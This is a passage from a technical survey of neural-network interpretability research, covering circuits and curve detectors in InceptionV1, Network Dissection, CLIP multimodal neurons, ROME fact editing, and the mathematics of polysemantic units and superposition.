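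- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in a layer.
- Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its three claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which was badly wrong. It also said that others had already suggested something like the first and third claims.

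The first claim overlaps most with dissection. A feature may be any direction, but in practice Olah and colleagues mostly studied single units. They cite the 2014 study of scene networks and Network Dissection among the analyses that had hinted at a rich world of features inside networks, and the 2018 ablation study by Morcos and colleagues among the reasons for doubt. They also thank Hendrik Strobelt, a co-author of GAN Dissection, for comments or support. So they knew this literature well, but the citations and thanks don't show that it shaped their plans.

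The second claim was the new one, because research on labelled units had mostly examined layers one at a time. The "audit trail" in Gunning's slides crossed several layers, but it didn't show what the weights computed.

"Zoom In" acknowledges that it has only anecdotal evidence for its third claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It reports curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a 50-layer ResNet, and some of the same simple features in networks trained on scenes. It also points out that earlier comparisons of networks could mislead, because a unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated but represent different features.

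In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also proposed a different standard of evidence, in which researchers make small claims about a network that an experiment could prove wrong, as a biologist might do with an organism. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how changing its weights will affect the network. Some other researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability, similar to Network Dissection's count of labelled units, and others wanted user studies, which DARPA's programme relied on.

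### Reading a curve detector from its weights

The best example from research on features and circuits is a group of ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. These units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The previous layer, mixed3a, has simpler curve detectors, and researchers study how the network builds the mixed3b units from them.

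The first step is to find out what the units in both layers respond to, usually from feature visualisations and real images. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare this to naming the variables in a program available only in compiled form. A weight of 0.3 between unit 40 and unit 379 means little until we know what the two units represent. Circuits research and dissection both begin by working out what single units represent, and this is the main thing they share.

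The second step is to pick one earlier unit and one later unit and look at the weights between them. The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions, two for relative position and one each for the earlier and later units. For one pair of units, the weights form a small grid, here 5 by 5. Each weight sets how strongly the earlier unit's activation at that position affects the later unit. A positive weight raises the later unit's activation and a negative weight lowers it.

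InceptionV1 adds a complication, because it squeezes the earlier layer into a few intermediate channels before applying the 5 by 5 filter. Those channels tend to mix several things and are hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues therefore multiply the two sets of weights together. If $A_{bj}$ is the weight from earlier unit $j$ to channel $b$, and $B_{ib}(x,y)$ is the weight from that channel to later unit $i$ at position $(x,y)$, the combined weight is

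$$W_{ij}(x,y) = \sum_b B_{ib}(x,y)\,A_{bj}.$$

This skips over the ReLU between the two steps, so it's an approximation.

The third step is to look for a pattern in the grid. When the two units respond most to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve of that orientation, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. When the earlier unit responds most to the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are stronger on the side where the curves line up better.

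Suppose, using invented numbers, the weights from the matching earlier unit are 1 at five positions along the curve, and the weights from the opposite unit are −1 at the same positions. A long curve at the right orientation gives the matching unit an activation of 2 at all five positions, so the later unit receives 10. The opposite curve gives −10, which ReLU turns into zero. A texture full of small curves in both orientations activates both earlier units, and their contributions cancel. The later unit therefore responds to a single clean curve but not to every curvy pattern.

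The same arrangement appears for the other curve units, rotated to match each one's orientation. This is good evidence that the pattern is real, because a pattern someone had only imagined in one grid would be unlikely to reappear in the others at the right angle.

The last step is to rebuild the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a small network by hand, using only the algorithm they had found. On artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations, its units responded much like the trained ones. This shows the algorithm is enough to produce approximately the right behaviour on curves, but the many small weights they left out could still do something else on other images.

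*Visualizing Weights* describes mapping the weights between hidden layers to algorithms as new to the circuits project, as far as its authors knew. It also covers problems with this approach. Each unit has a long tail of small weights that nobody has time to inspect. Multiplying weights across layers can also hide a connection. For example, some units detect the boundary between a finely patterned region and a smooth one, whichever side the fine pattern is on. A unit for fine patterns two layers earlier excites such a detector in one case and inhibits it in the other, so the combined weight is close to zero even though the influence is strong.

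Even so, the approach found features that Network Dissection would have missed. The units that contribute to these boundary detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, perhaps because an object in focus often stands against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues didn't expect to find these units, and no label in Broden describes them.

A larger circuit spans four layers and detects dogs' heads. It has separate paths for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other, and then combines them in units that respond to both. Someone who looked only at what these final units respond to would take them for ordinary dog detectors, and would have to examine the weights to see that the network handles the two directions separately.

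It is unclear how far this way of reading weights extends to whole networks. Olah and colleagues also found a car detector whose output the next layer spread over units that mostly detect dogs, which makes the weights there much harder to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still describes reading a network like a computer program as an ambition, and lists units that contribute to several features first among the obstacles.

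### Seven kinds of evidence for one feature

The circuits researchers also collected many more kinds of evidence for each unit than dissection had. *Zoom In* lists seven for the curve detectors:

| Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Feature visualisation | Pictures made to activate the units show curves |
| Images from the dataset | Strong activations come from curves at the expected angle, moderate ones from imperfect curves |
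| Artificial images | The units respond to drawn curves near the right angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated images | As an image turns, one unit's activation falls and the next unit's rises |
| Weights from earlier units | They form an algorithm for detecting curves |
| Weights to later units | Units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors as expected |
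| Weights written by hand | They largely reproduce the units' behaviour |

Network Dissection relies on images from a dataset and adds an overlap score. Using artificial and rotated images is standard in visual neuroscience, as *Zoom In* acknowledges, so those methods didn't come from dissection. Bau's work also drew on neuroscience, so some of what the two lines have in common comes from a shared source rather than from one influencing the other.

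*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested one unit, 3b:379, in detail. The unit is active in only 11 percent of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Drawn curves activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference.

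The evidence is less clear for weak activations, which are far more common than strong ones. They estimated that most images with a suitable curve activated the unit weakly or not at all. They attributed this partly to sorting mistakes and the rarity of clear curves, and for that reason published no figures for precision and recall. Gale and colleagues would object, since low recall was their main evidence against object detectors.

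Cammarata and colleagues preferred to weight each image by its activation, on the grounds that strong activations influence later layers more:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{curves}} a(x)}{\sum_x a(x)}.$$

An image with an activation of 400 then counts as much as eight images with an activation of 50. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the unit's total activation, leaving 45 percent to explain. The result is much stronger than the overlap scores of most labelled units, though the two measures aren't comparable.

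Some of the remainder may be curves that Cammarata missed. When the researchers visualized what had activated the unit in these images, faint curves often appeared. But they made the visualizations from the same network's activations and weights, so these show that the network treated something as a curve. An independent person would still have to check whether the original image contains one.

Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations. The project took months instead of the planned week and covered only ten units in one layer, whereas Network Dissection labels a whole layer automatically. The two approaches therefore suit different purposes, and studying thousands of units the way Cammarata studied one would make little sense.

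### Units in CLIP that respond to a word and a picture

In 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* examined CLIP, the model behind CLIP-Dissect. Seven of the paper's eight authors also wrote articles on circuits, according to the author lists in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers.

Goh and colleagues found a unit in CLIP that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders, and to the written word "spider". They compared it with cells that Quian Quiroga and colleagues had found in people, some of which respond to both a famous person's face and the written name. Other units in CLIP respond to particular emotions or regions of the world.

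These units are hard to fit into Network Dissection's scheme. The word "spider" on a page and a man in a red costume have no shape, texture or material in common, so people marking regions of an image would label them differently. They share a meaning, which CLIP presumably learned from the text that accompanied its training images.

The units also suggested a way to fool the model. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper note with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This is a good test of the description, because the description predicts this specific mistake. The same weakness could affect CLIP-Dissect's labels, because writing in a probe image could make CLIP match the image to a word unrelated to the rest of the picture.

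### From switching units to rewriting a layer

The other route starts with the interventions on GANs, which changed about 20 units in one image at a time. In his thesis, Bau moves from asking what single units do to asking how a generator represents the rules that relate one concept to another. This shift introduces the idea of a layer as a memory of keys and values.

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) introduced the editing method described in the retrospective on EQUAS. The method changes a layer's weights along a direction $d$, and the choice of $d$ determines how much else changes. Besides putting trees on towers, it can put hats on horses and remove watermarks from pictures of churches, as examples in the thesis show.

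Suppose the layer has weights $W$ and already handles many keys $k_i$. We want new weights $W'$ that give the new value $v^*$ for the key $k^*$ and otherwise change the outputs as little as possible:

$$\min_{W'} \sum_i \lVert W'k_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k^* = v^*.$$

The solution is to use

$$d = C^{-1}k^*, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^T.$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions are most common among the existing keys, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the correction along those directions. Suppose each key has two numbers and $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so most existing keys lie along the first axis. If the new key is (1, 1), then $d$ is (0.01, 1). An existing key at (1, 0) receives about 1 percent of the correction, compared with 50 percent if we had used $d = k^*$.

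The method doesn't rely on single units, but it keeps the test used in GAN Dissection, which is to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as predicted.

### Editing a fact in a language model

Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the same update to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), calling their method ROME, for rank-one model editing. Bau had thanked Kevin Meng, the paper's first author, in his 2021 thesis.

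They first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They ran it normally and stored all the activations. Next, they ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. In further noisy runs, they restored the stored activation at one word and one layer at a time. If $h$ is the restored activation, its effect is

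$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}, h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Restoring activations had a large effect at the last word of the subject, in the middle layers. Much of it came from the fully connected parts of those layers, which researchers call MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers store such facts, and changed the weights of one of them:

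| | Image generator, 2020 | Language model, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights changed | One convolutional layer | The second weight matrix of one MLP |
| Key | Activations where the change should apply, such as the tops of towers | Activations at the last word of the subject |
| Value | Activations taken from an example of the new object | Activations found by gradient descent that produce the new answer |
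| Existing keys to protect | From a sample of generated images | From a sample of Wikipedia text |

After such an edit, a model can answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, even when the question is reworded. Most of its answers about other landmarks stay the same.

ROME's update is the one from the image generator, with the same $C^{-1}k^*$, which makes this claim of influence easier to check than most in the field. Other parts of ROME have different sources. Its search for the right layer uses causal mediation analysis, which other researchers had already applied to language models, and Geva and colleagues had already described the MLPs of language models as key-value memories.

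Locating a fact and editing it turned out to be less closely related than ROME suggested. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues compared the two for many facts. Whether an edit succeeded depended heavily on which layer they edited, but the search results for that fact added almost nothing to predictions of success. Edits often worked well in layers where the search had found little sign of the fact. Under several other definitions of an edit, the search results improved the predictions slightly at best.

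One likely reason is that information passes through many layers before the answer, and a strong enough change at any layer can replace that information, wherever it came from. So a successful edit shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the fact was stored there. Similarly, adding a door to a generator's image by activating 20 units doesn't prove that those units produce every door.

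### Competing histories of the field

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability research into three strands: building models that are easy to understand, explaining single decisions, and explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems. It calls the third strand mechanistic interpretability and gives feature visualisation and network dissection as early examples.

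The survey, written by researchers in the field, clearly treats dissection as part of the field's history. However, Bau is one of its 29 authors, so this isn't an independent judgement. Other accounts start elsewhere. Gorton (2024), who returned to InceptionV1 with newer tools, describes understanding that network as the "original project". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review by Sawant and Krejčí, traces the field's origins through heat maps, simple classifiers trained on hidden layers, and studies of attention in language models. That history leaves out the labelling of units in image networks, probably because the review concentrates on recent work on transformers and normally includes nothing from before 2018.

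The word "mechanistic" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes technical meanings from cultural ones. The narrow technical meaning covers research that establishes causes inside a model, while the broad one covers any research on a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers the work of a particular community, with close ties to AI safety, that formed around Olah and others. People also use the word loosely for interpretability research in general.

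Whether dissection counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on which of these definitions we choose. GAN Dissection meets the narrow technical definition because it intervenes on units and measures the effect. Network Dissection meets only the broad one because its overlap score is a correlation. Neither began in the community that adopted the name, so much of the argument over who founded the field is about who belongs to that community.

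Stephen Casper, another author of the 2025 survey, made a sharper criticism in a 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety had cut themselves off from the wider literature and had rediscovered or renamed existing ideas. One of his examples is that work on polysemantic units and superposition overlaps with older research on "disentangled" representations, in which each unit stands for one property.

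Casper's criticism doesn't fit the Distill articles very well. *Zoom In* says that separating the meanings of polysemantic units is essentially the problem that the disentanglement literature studies, though it notes that this literature mostly deals with known features in generative models. *Feature Visualization* tested its own impressions against the published results on random directions. The criticism is more convincing for the basic idea that a network can represent many things as overlapping patterns over the same units, which Hinton and colleagues had explained in 1986. It is harder to find earlier work that reads an algorithm from the weights between hidden units.

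## Why does one unit often respond to several concepts?

AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, while Broden has labels for almost 1,200 concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, took this kind of shortage as a sign that a layer has to combine units, and measured how much better a combination matches a concept than the best single unit. Their measurements are better evidence for combined units than the shortage is, since the network may not represent many of Broden's concepts. The usual explanation for their results is now superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Other explanations exist, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

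### Learning a combination of units for each concept

Net2Vec keeps Network Dissection's images and thresholds but learns one weight per unit for each concept. If $A_k(x)$ is the activation map of unit $k$ and $T_k$ is the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5 percent of positions, the predicted region for the concept is

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right).$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the unit's activation exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as part of the concept if this value is above 1/2. Weights can be negative, so activity in a grass unit can count against "sheep".

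Fong and Vedaldi learned these weights for the 682 concepts with pixel labels and scored the results by IoU on separate images. They also tried a simpler task, deciding whether an image contains the concept at all, using each unit's average activation and 1,189 concepts. The table shows how often the combination did at least as well as the best single unit in AlexNet:

| Convolutional layer | Marking the concept's region | Detecting its presence |
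| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A single unit is one of the possible combinations, so a well-trained combination should almost never do worse than a single unit. Most of the concepts for which it did worse had fewer than 100 training images or covered less than 1 percent of the picture, which made the weights hard to learn. The 75.7 percent therefore probably understates the advantage of combining units. On the presence task, the comparison may be slightly unfair to single units, because the unit tested was the one with the largest weight in the full combination, which may not be the best unit to use alone.

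Combining units often improved performance by a factor of two to four in supervised networks and five to six in self-supervised ones. So although Network Dissection found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, these networks may represent many of the same objects as supervised ones, but across several units.

Representing a concept usually takes only some of the layer's units. Performance at marking a concept's region in an image peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Performance at detecting whether a concept was present stopped improving by about 50 units for most categories, roughly in line with what Agrawal and colleagues had found in 2014.

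Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each unit was the best match for. Some units in every layer were the best match for 20 or more concepts, and many were for none. Some sharing is unavoidable with 682 concepts and 256 units, and concepts that share a unit may be related. For example, unit 66 in the fifth layer helps to identify sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torsos of farm animals, a single feature that Broden doesn't label.

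Even the best unit for a concept misses many examples of it. In many pictures of dogs and trains, the best single unit's mask didn't overlap the object at all, often because the unit's activation didn't exceed the threshold anywhere in the image.

But Fong and Vedaldi also found that, for 82 percent of concepts in the fifth layer, a unit's own IoU correlated significantly with its weight in the combination, counting negative weights as zero. A Network Dissection score therefore gives some idea of how much a unit contributes to a concept, even if the unit doesn't represent the concept alone. With 256 units, a correlation of only about 0.16 is significant, though Fong and Vedaldi describe many of the correlations as strong.

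### Concepts as directions

Each set of weights in Net2Vec is a direction in the layer's space. Two other methods from 2018 also represent concepts this way. The first, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on other pictures. The classifier's weights give a direction $v$. If $f(h)$ is the network's score for "zebra" when the layer has activations $h$, then

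$$\nabla f(h) \cdot v$$

is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move towards "stripes". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive. It tests whether the class score is sensitive to the concept, which Net2Vec doesn't do.

Interpretable Basis Decomposition, from the group behind Network Dissection, explains a single answer. It approximates the weights for a class by a sum of concept directions $q_i$ with a remainder $r$:

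$$w_{\text{class}} = \sum_i s_i q_i + r.$$

Multiplying each term by the image's activations shows how much each concept contributes to the score. The result is similar to the list of labelled units that Zhou and colleagues produced for the fishing picture, but uses learned directions instead of units.

Comparing directions also shows which concepts a network represents similarly. In Net2Vec, the direction for "dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "cat" and 0.73 with "horse". Subtracting "green" from "grass" and adding "blue" gives a direction whose nearest concept is "sky", although the cosine similarity is only 0.17.

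One direction per concept can still be too simple. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, learned a separate direction for each concept in each image. The directions for one concept sometimes formed several clusters, such as nearby and distant cars, and the directions for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. A single direction per concept averages over such clusters.

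### Units for cats and cars

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues discuss the best-known example, unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The unit seems to respond to each separately rather than to some subtle property they share, since the pictures generated to activate it show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

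A unit can also respond to several related things, such as dogs' heads facing left and dogs' heads facing right. *Zoom In* calls such units multifaceted and treats polysemantic units as the special case in which the things are unrelated. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, the earliest example of a polysemantic unit in machine learning appeared in the supplement to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on multifaceted neurons.

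Polysemantic units are a serious problem for reading circuits from weights. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

*Zoom In* also describes how such units can arise. In mixed4c, a layer in the later half of InceptionV1, one unit detects cars. Its weights from earlier units show that car windows excite it at the top of the patch it covers, and wheels at the bottom. Its output then goes to a number of units in the next layer that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than to another car unit.

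It may seem that the network would then confuse cars with dogs. Here is an invented example of how it could keep them apart. Suppose a layer has four units, A to D, and each feature activates two of them with strength 1. Floppy-eared dogs activate A and B, pointed-eared dogs activate C and D, and cars activate A and C. A later unit can detect cars by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(A + C - B - D).$$

This gives 2 for a car and 0 for either kind of dog. There are six ways to choose two of the four units, so the layer can store six features, and a similar formula detects each. Every unit then responds to three of the six features. The arrangement fails when certain features appear together. If both kinds of dog are in the picture, all four units have the value 1, and the formula for each kind gives 0.

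Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it frees units for more important tasks. Cars and dogs would be good candidates to share a unit because they rarely occur at the same position in an image. The circuit shows that InceptionV1 had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so the mixing isn't due to an inability to tell them apart. The circuit is weaker evidence of why they were mixed, because nobody showed that the layer was short of units, and features can also end up on the same unit by chance.

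### Two features in one dimension

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether training produces superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. Its features are just numbers in a list $x$, so there is no doubt about what they are. The network compresses the list with a matrix $W$ that has fewer rows than there are features, then tries to reconstruct it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

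Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

We can work out the smallest case by hand. There are two features and one dimension, with no bias $b$. Each feature is independently active with probability $p$. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, and an inactive one is 0. The network can store only the first feature, with $W = [1, 0]$, or it can store both in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$. In the second case it keeps the single number $x_1 - x_2$, and reconstructs the first feature from the positive values and the second from the negative values:

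| Features | Number stored | Reconstruction | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.3) | −0.3 | (0, 0.3) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

If the network stores only the first feature, it loses the second whenever the second is active. The average square of a random value between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is $p/3$ when both features are equally important. If the network stores both, it makes an error only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each reconstruction is then too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the two errors add up to 1/3 and the loss is $p^2/3$. For features that are active 5 percent of the time, storing both reduces the loss from 0.0167 to 0.0008.

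If the second feature has importance $I$, no greater than 1, dropping it costs $Ip/3$ and storing both costs $(1 + I)p^2/6$. Storing both is better when

$$p < \frac{2I}{1 + I}.$$

A minor feature is worth storing only if it rarely interferes with the important one. With $I = 0.1$, the features must be active less than 18 percent of the time.

Without the ReLU, the reconstruction of (0.8, 0) would be (0.8, −0.8), and storing both features would give a loss of $2p/3$, twice the loss from dropping one. A network that drops the second feature can also use a bias to output that feature's average value instead of zero, which lowers the loss to $p/3 - p^2/4$. If the features are equally important, the arrangement $[1, -1]$ without a bias then has the lower loss only if $p$ is below 4/7, although adding a bias to it could raise this limit.

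The result also depends on which values the features can take. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the same case with features that are either 0 or 1. When both features are active, they cancel completely. Dropping one feature gives an expected loss of $p$ and storing both gives $2p^2$, so storing both is better only when $p$ is below 1/2.

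In their version, the best linear reconstruction explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. With ReLU, the share explained is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 95 percent when $p$ is 0.05. A linear classifier can therefore detect a feature only weakly even when the feature is present and easy for the next layer to use.

### Larger toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* trained networks on two features, varying the features' importance and sparsity. As the formulas predict, the best solution changed abruptly from dropping one feature to storing both. With five features in two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when features were usually active. When features were rarely active and equally important, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

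If $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, the share of a dimension that the feature gets is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature with its own dimension has a share of 1. Two features in opposite directions each get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features at 120 degrees in a plane have pairwise dot products of −1/2, so each gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at a few such fractions, and the networks stored two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity.

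Large layers have much more room for this than the small examples suggest. A space of 256 dimensions has only 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. If we put 1,197 directions in 256 dimensions, one for each concept in Broden, the Welch bound implies that the largest overlap between two of them is at least 0.055, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical. Random directions typically overlap by about 0.06, although some pairs overlap much more. So geometry doesn't prevent a layer of 256 units from representing every concept in Broden, as long as few of the concepts are active together.

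The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. It is less clear how much of this applies to vision networks, whose features aren't independent and which have to compute new features as well as store them.

### When many features appear at once

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to explain why the number of active features matters. It represents red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) has the same position as a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3). If a colour can contain at most two of the three, each position corresponds to only one colour.

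They then prove how many on-off features can be active at once before the toy model's formula fails to identify them. With $d$ units and well-spread directions, the formula can identify every set of up to roughly $\sqrt{d}$ active features, and almost every random set of up to roughly $d/\log n$, where $n$ is the total number of features. For 256 units, the first limit is about 16, ignoring constant factors. The theory doesn't establish whether training produces directions arranged this way.

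In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove how much superposition can reduce error when features are equally important and a power function, such as $t^3$, replaces ReLU. Without superposition, a network with $d$ hidden units can remove an amount of error proportional to $pd$. With superposition and $t^3$, the amount is proportional to $pd^3$, which is about a hundred times larger for ten units, ignoring constants. This applies only when there are more than $d^3$ features and they are very rare, with $p$ below about $1/d^3$, or one in a thousand for ten units.

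The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, a critic of object detectors, had earlier argued that a network is more likely to develop dedicated units when it must represent several things at once. If each word is a pattern over many units, holding two words in memory adds their patterns together (superposition), and the resulting blend could also belong to a different pair of words. This problem is called the "superposition catastrophe". According to Gale and colleagues, Bowers and others trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to recall lists of words. Some units became perfectly selective for one letter or word, but no such units appeared when the networks learned words one at a time.

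This fits the toy model better than it may seem. The two kinds of dog in the four-unit example illustrate the superposition catastrophe on a small scale, and the toy network also gives features their own dimensions when they are often active together. Bowers studied a task in which features are often active together, while research on superposition mostly assumes that this is rare.

Vision networks may fall in between. Bowers's argument could explain why networks trained on scenes have more object detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, but another possible explanation is that objects are useful for recognising scenes. A convolutional layer has separate activations for each position, so a lamp and a bed in the same bedroom needn't interfere unless they are close together.

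### Other reasons for mixed units

A unit can respond to several features even when the layer has enough dimensions for all of them. Suppose a layer has two units and represents lamps and trees along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes. Both units respond to lamps and to trees, but the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating the axes would give each feature its own unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the same possibility for layers in which nothing favours the original axes. The rotation test makes it unlikely that AlexNet's axes are completely arbitrary, but many features could still be only partly aligned with them.

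Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of features rather than the responses of units. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. The directions for the rotated lamps and trees don't overlap, so they don't meet this definition.

Features can also share a unit by chance. Lecomte and colleagues studied small networks with at least as many units as features. In these networks, the random starting weights make each feature slightly stronger on some units than on others. A penalty on activity, or noise during training, can then concentrate each feature on one unit, and two features may end up on the same one. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises their result as showing that this can happen even when units outnumber features. As a rough illustration, if 256 features each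 settled on one of 1,024 units at random, we would expect about 32 pairs to share a unit.

The starting weights can also make units less polysemantic. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) started training with negative biases and found that many units each came to respond to a single feature, with no increase in the loss, even when there were fewer units than features. So at least in that toy task, a shortage of units doesn't force most of them to be polysemantic.

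Features may also share dimensions because they are related. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe marine biology and abstract algebra as subjects that can share dimensions because they rarely appear together. They contrast these with the days of the week, whose arrangement may reflect their order. Separating marine biology from abstract algebra would make the network easier to read, but treating the seven days as unrelated directions would lose information. The overlap between "dog" and "cat" in Net2Vec is probably more like the days of the week, since the animals have many parts in common.

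These explanations are hard to tell apart in a trained network. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units, it detected more concepts. A shortage of units in the original layer would explain this, but so would chance collisions, which would be rarer in a wider layer. Recovering more features than the layer has units would be strong evidence for superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and redundancy caused by noise each contribute to polysemantic units in a trained model.

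### What the strongest images hide

When a unit responds to several concepts, a label chosen from its top images can miss most of them. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 6 to 14 on a thousand pictures of dogs, with an average of 10, and from 2 to 6 on a thousand pictures of cars, with an average of 4. The top 60 images all show dogs, so the 2014 method would label the unit a dog detector with perfect precision, even though cars account for 29 percent of its total activation. Network Dissection would also miss the cars if the unit's threshold were above 6.

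The concepts that a unit's label leaves out can matter to the rest of the network. For example, a later unit might detect cars by adding up weak car signals from several units labelled only as dog units. Someone relying on those labels would see strong weights from dog units to a car unit, and might conclude that the network treats dogs as evidence for cars.

Even with accurate labels for every feature, some weights between features would be misleading. If the directions for dogs and cars overlap, a later unit that takes input from the car direction also has a small weight from dogs, even if that weight serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and consider them a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general, rather than explaining what the model does on one example.

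Random directions can also have coherent themes in language models, as Szegedy and colleagues saw in vision networks. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that found such themes in a language model about as often for random directions as for neurons.

Fong and Vedaldi suggested showing images from each tenth of the range of scores instead of only the highest-scoring ones. When they did this for dogs and airplanes, the masks from the best single unit made sense only towards the top of the range, while those from a combination of units were informative for most of the images. This method shows how often a unit misses its concept, but finding the unit's other meanings would also require images without that concept.

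### Measuring superposition in trained networks

In a trained network, nobody has a list of the true features to count. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate their number with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They work out each direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation and calculate the number of effective features:

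$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as four effective features, but if one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, they count as only about 1.2. Dividing the number of effective features, $F$, by the number of units gives the degree of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has units.

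In toy models, where the true values are known, the estimates correlated with them at 0.94. Dropout reduced the number of effective features. Zhou and colleagues had found that dropout on AlexNet's fifth layer left fewer units that matched a concept. The two studies used different networks, but together they suggest that less superposition doesn't necessarily make individual units easier to interpret. A network trained with dropout may represent fewer features and spread each over more units, so that it still works when some are switched off.

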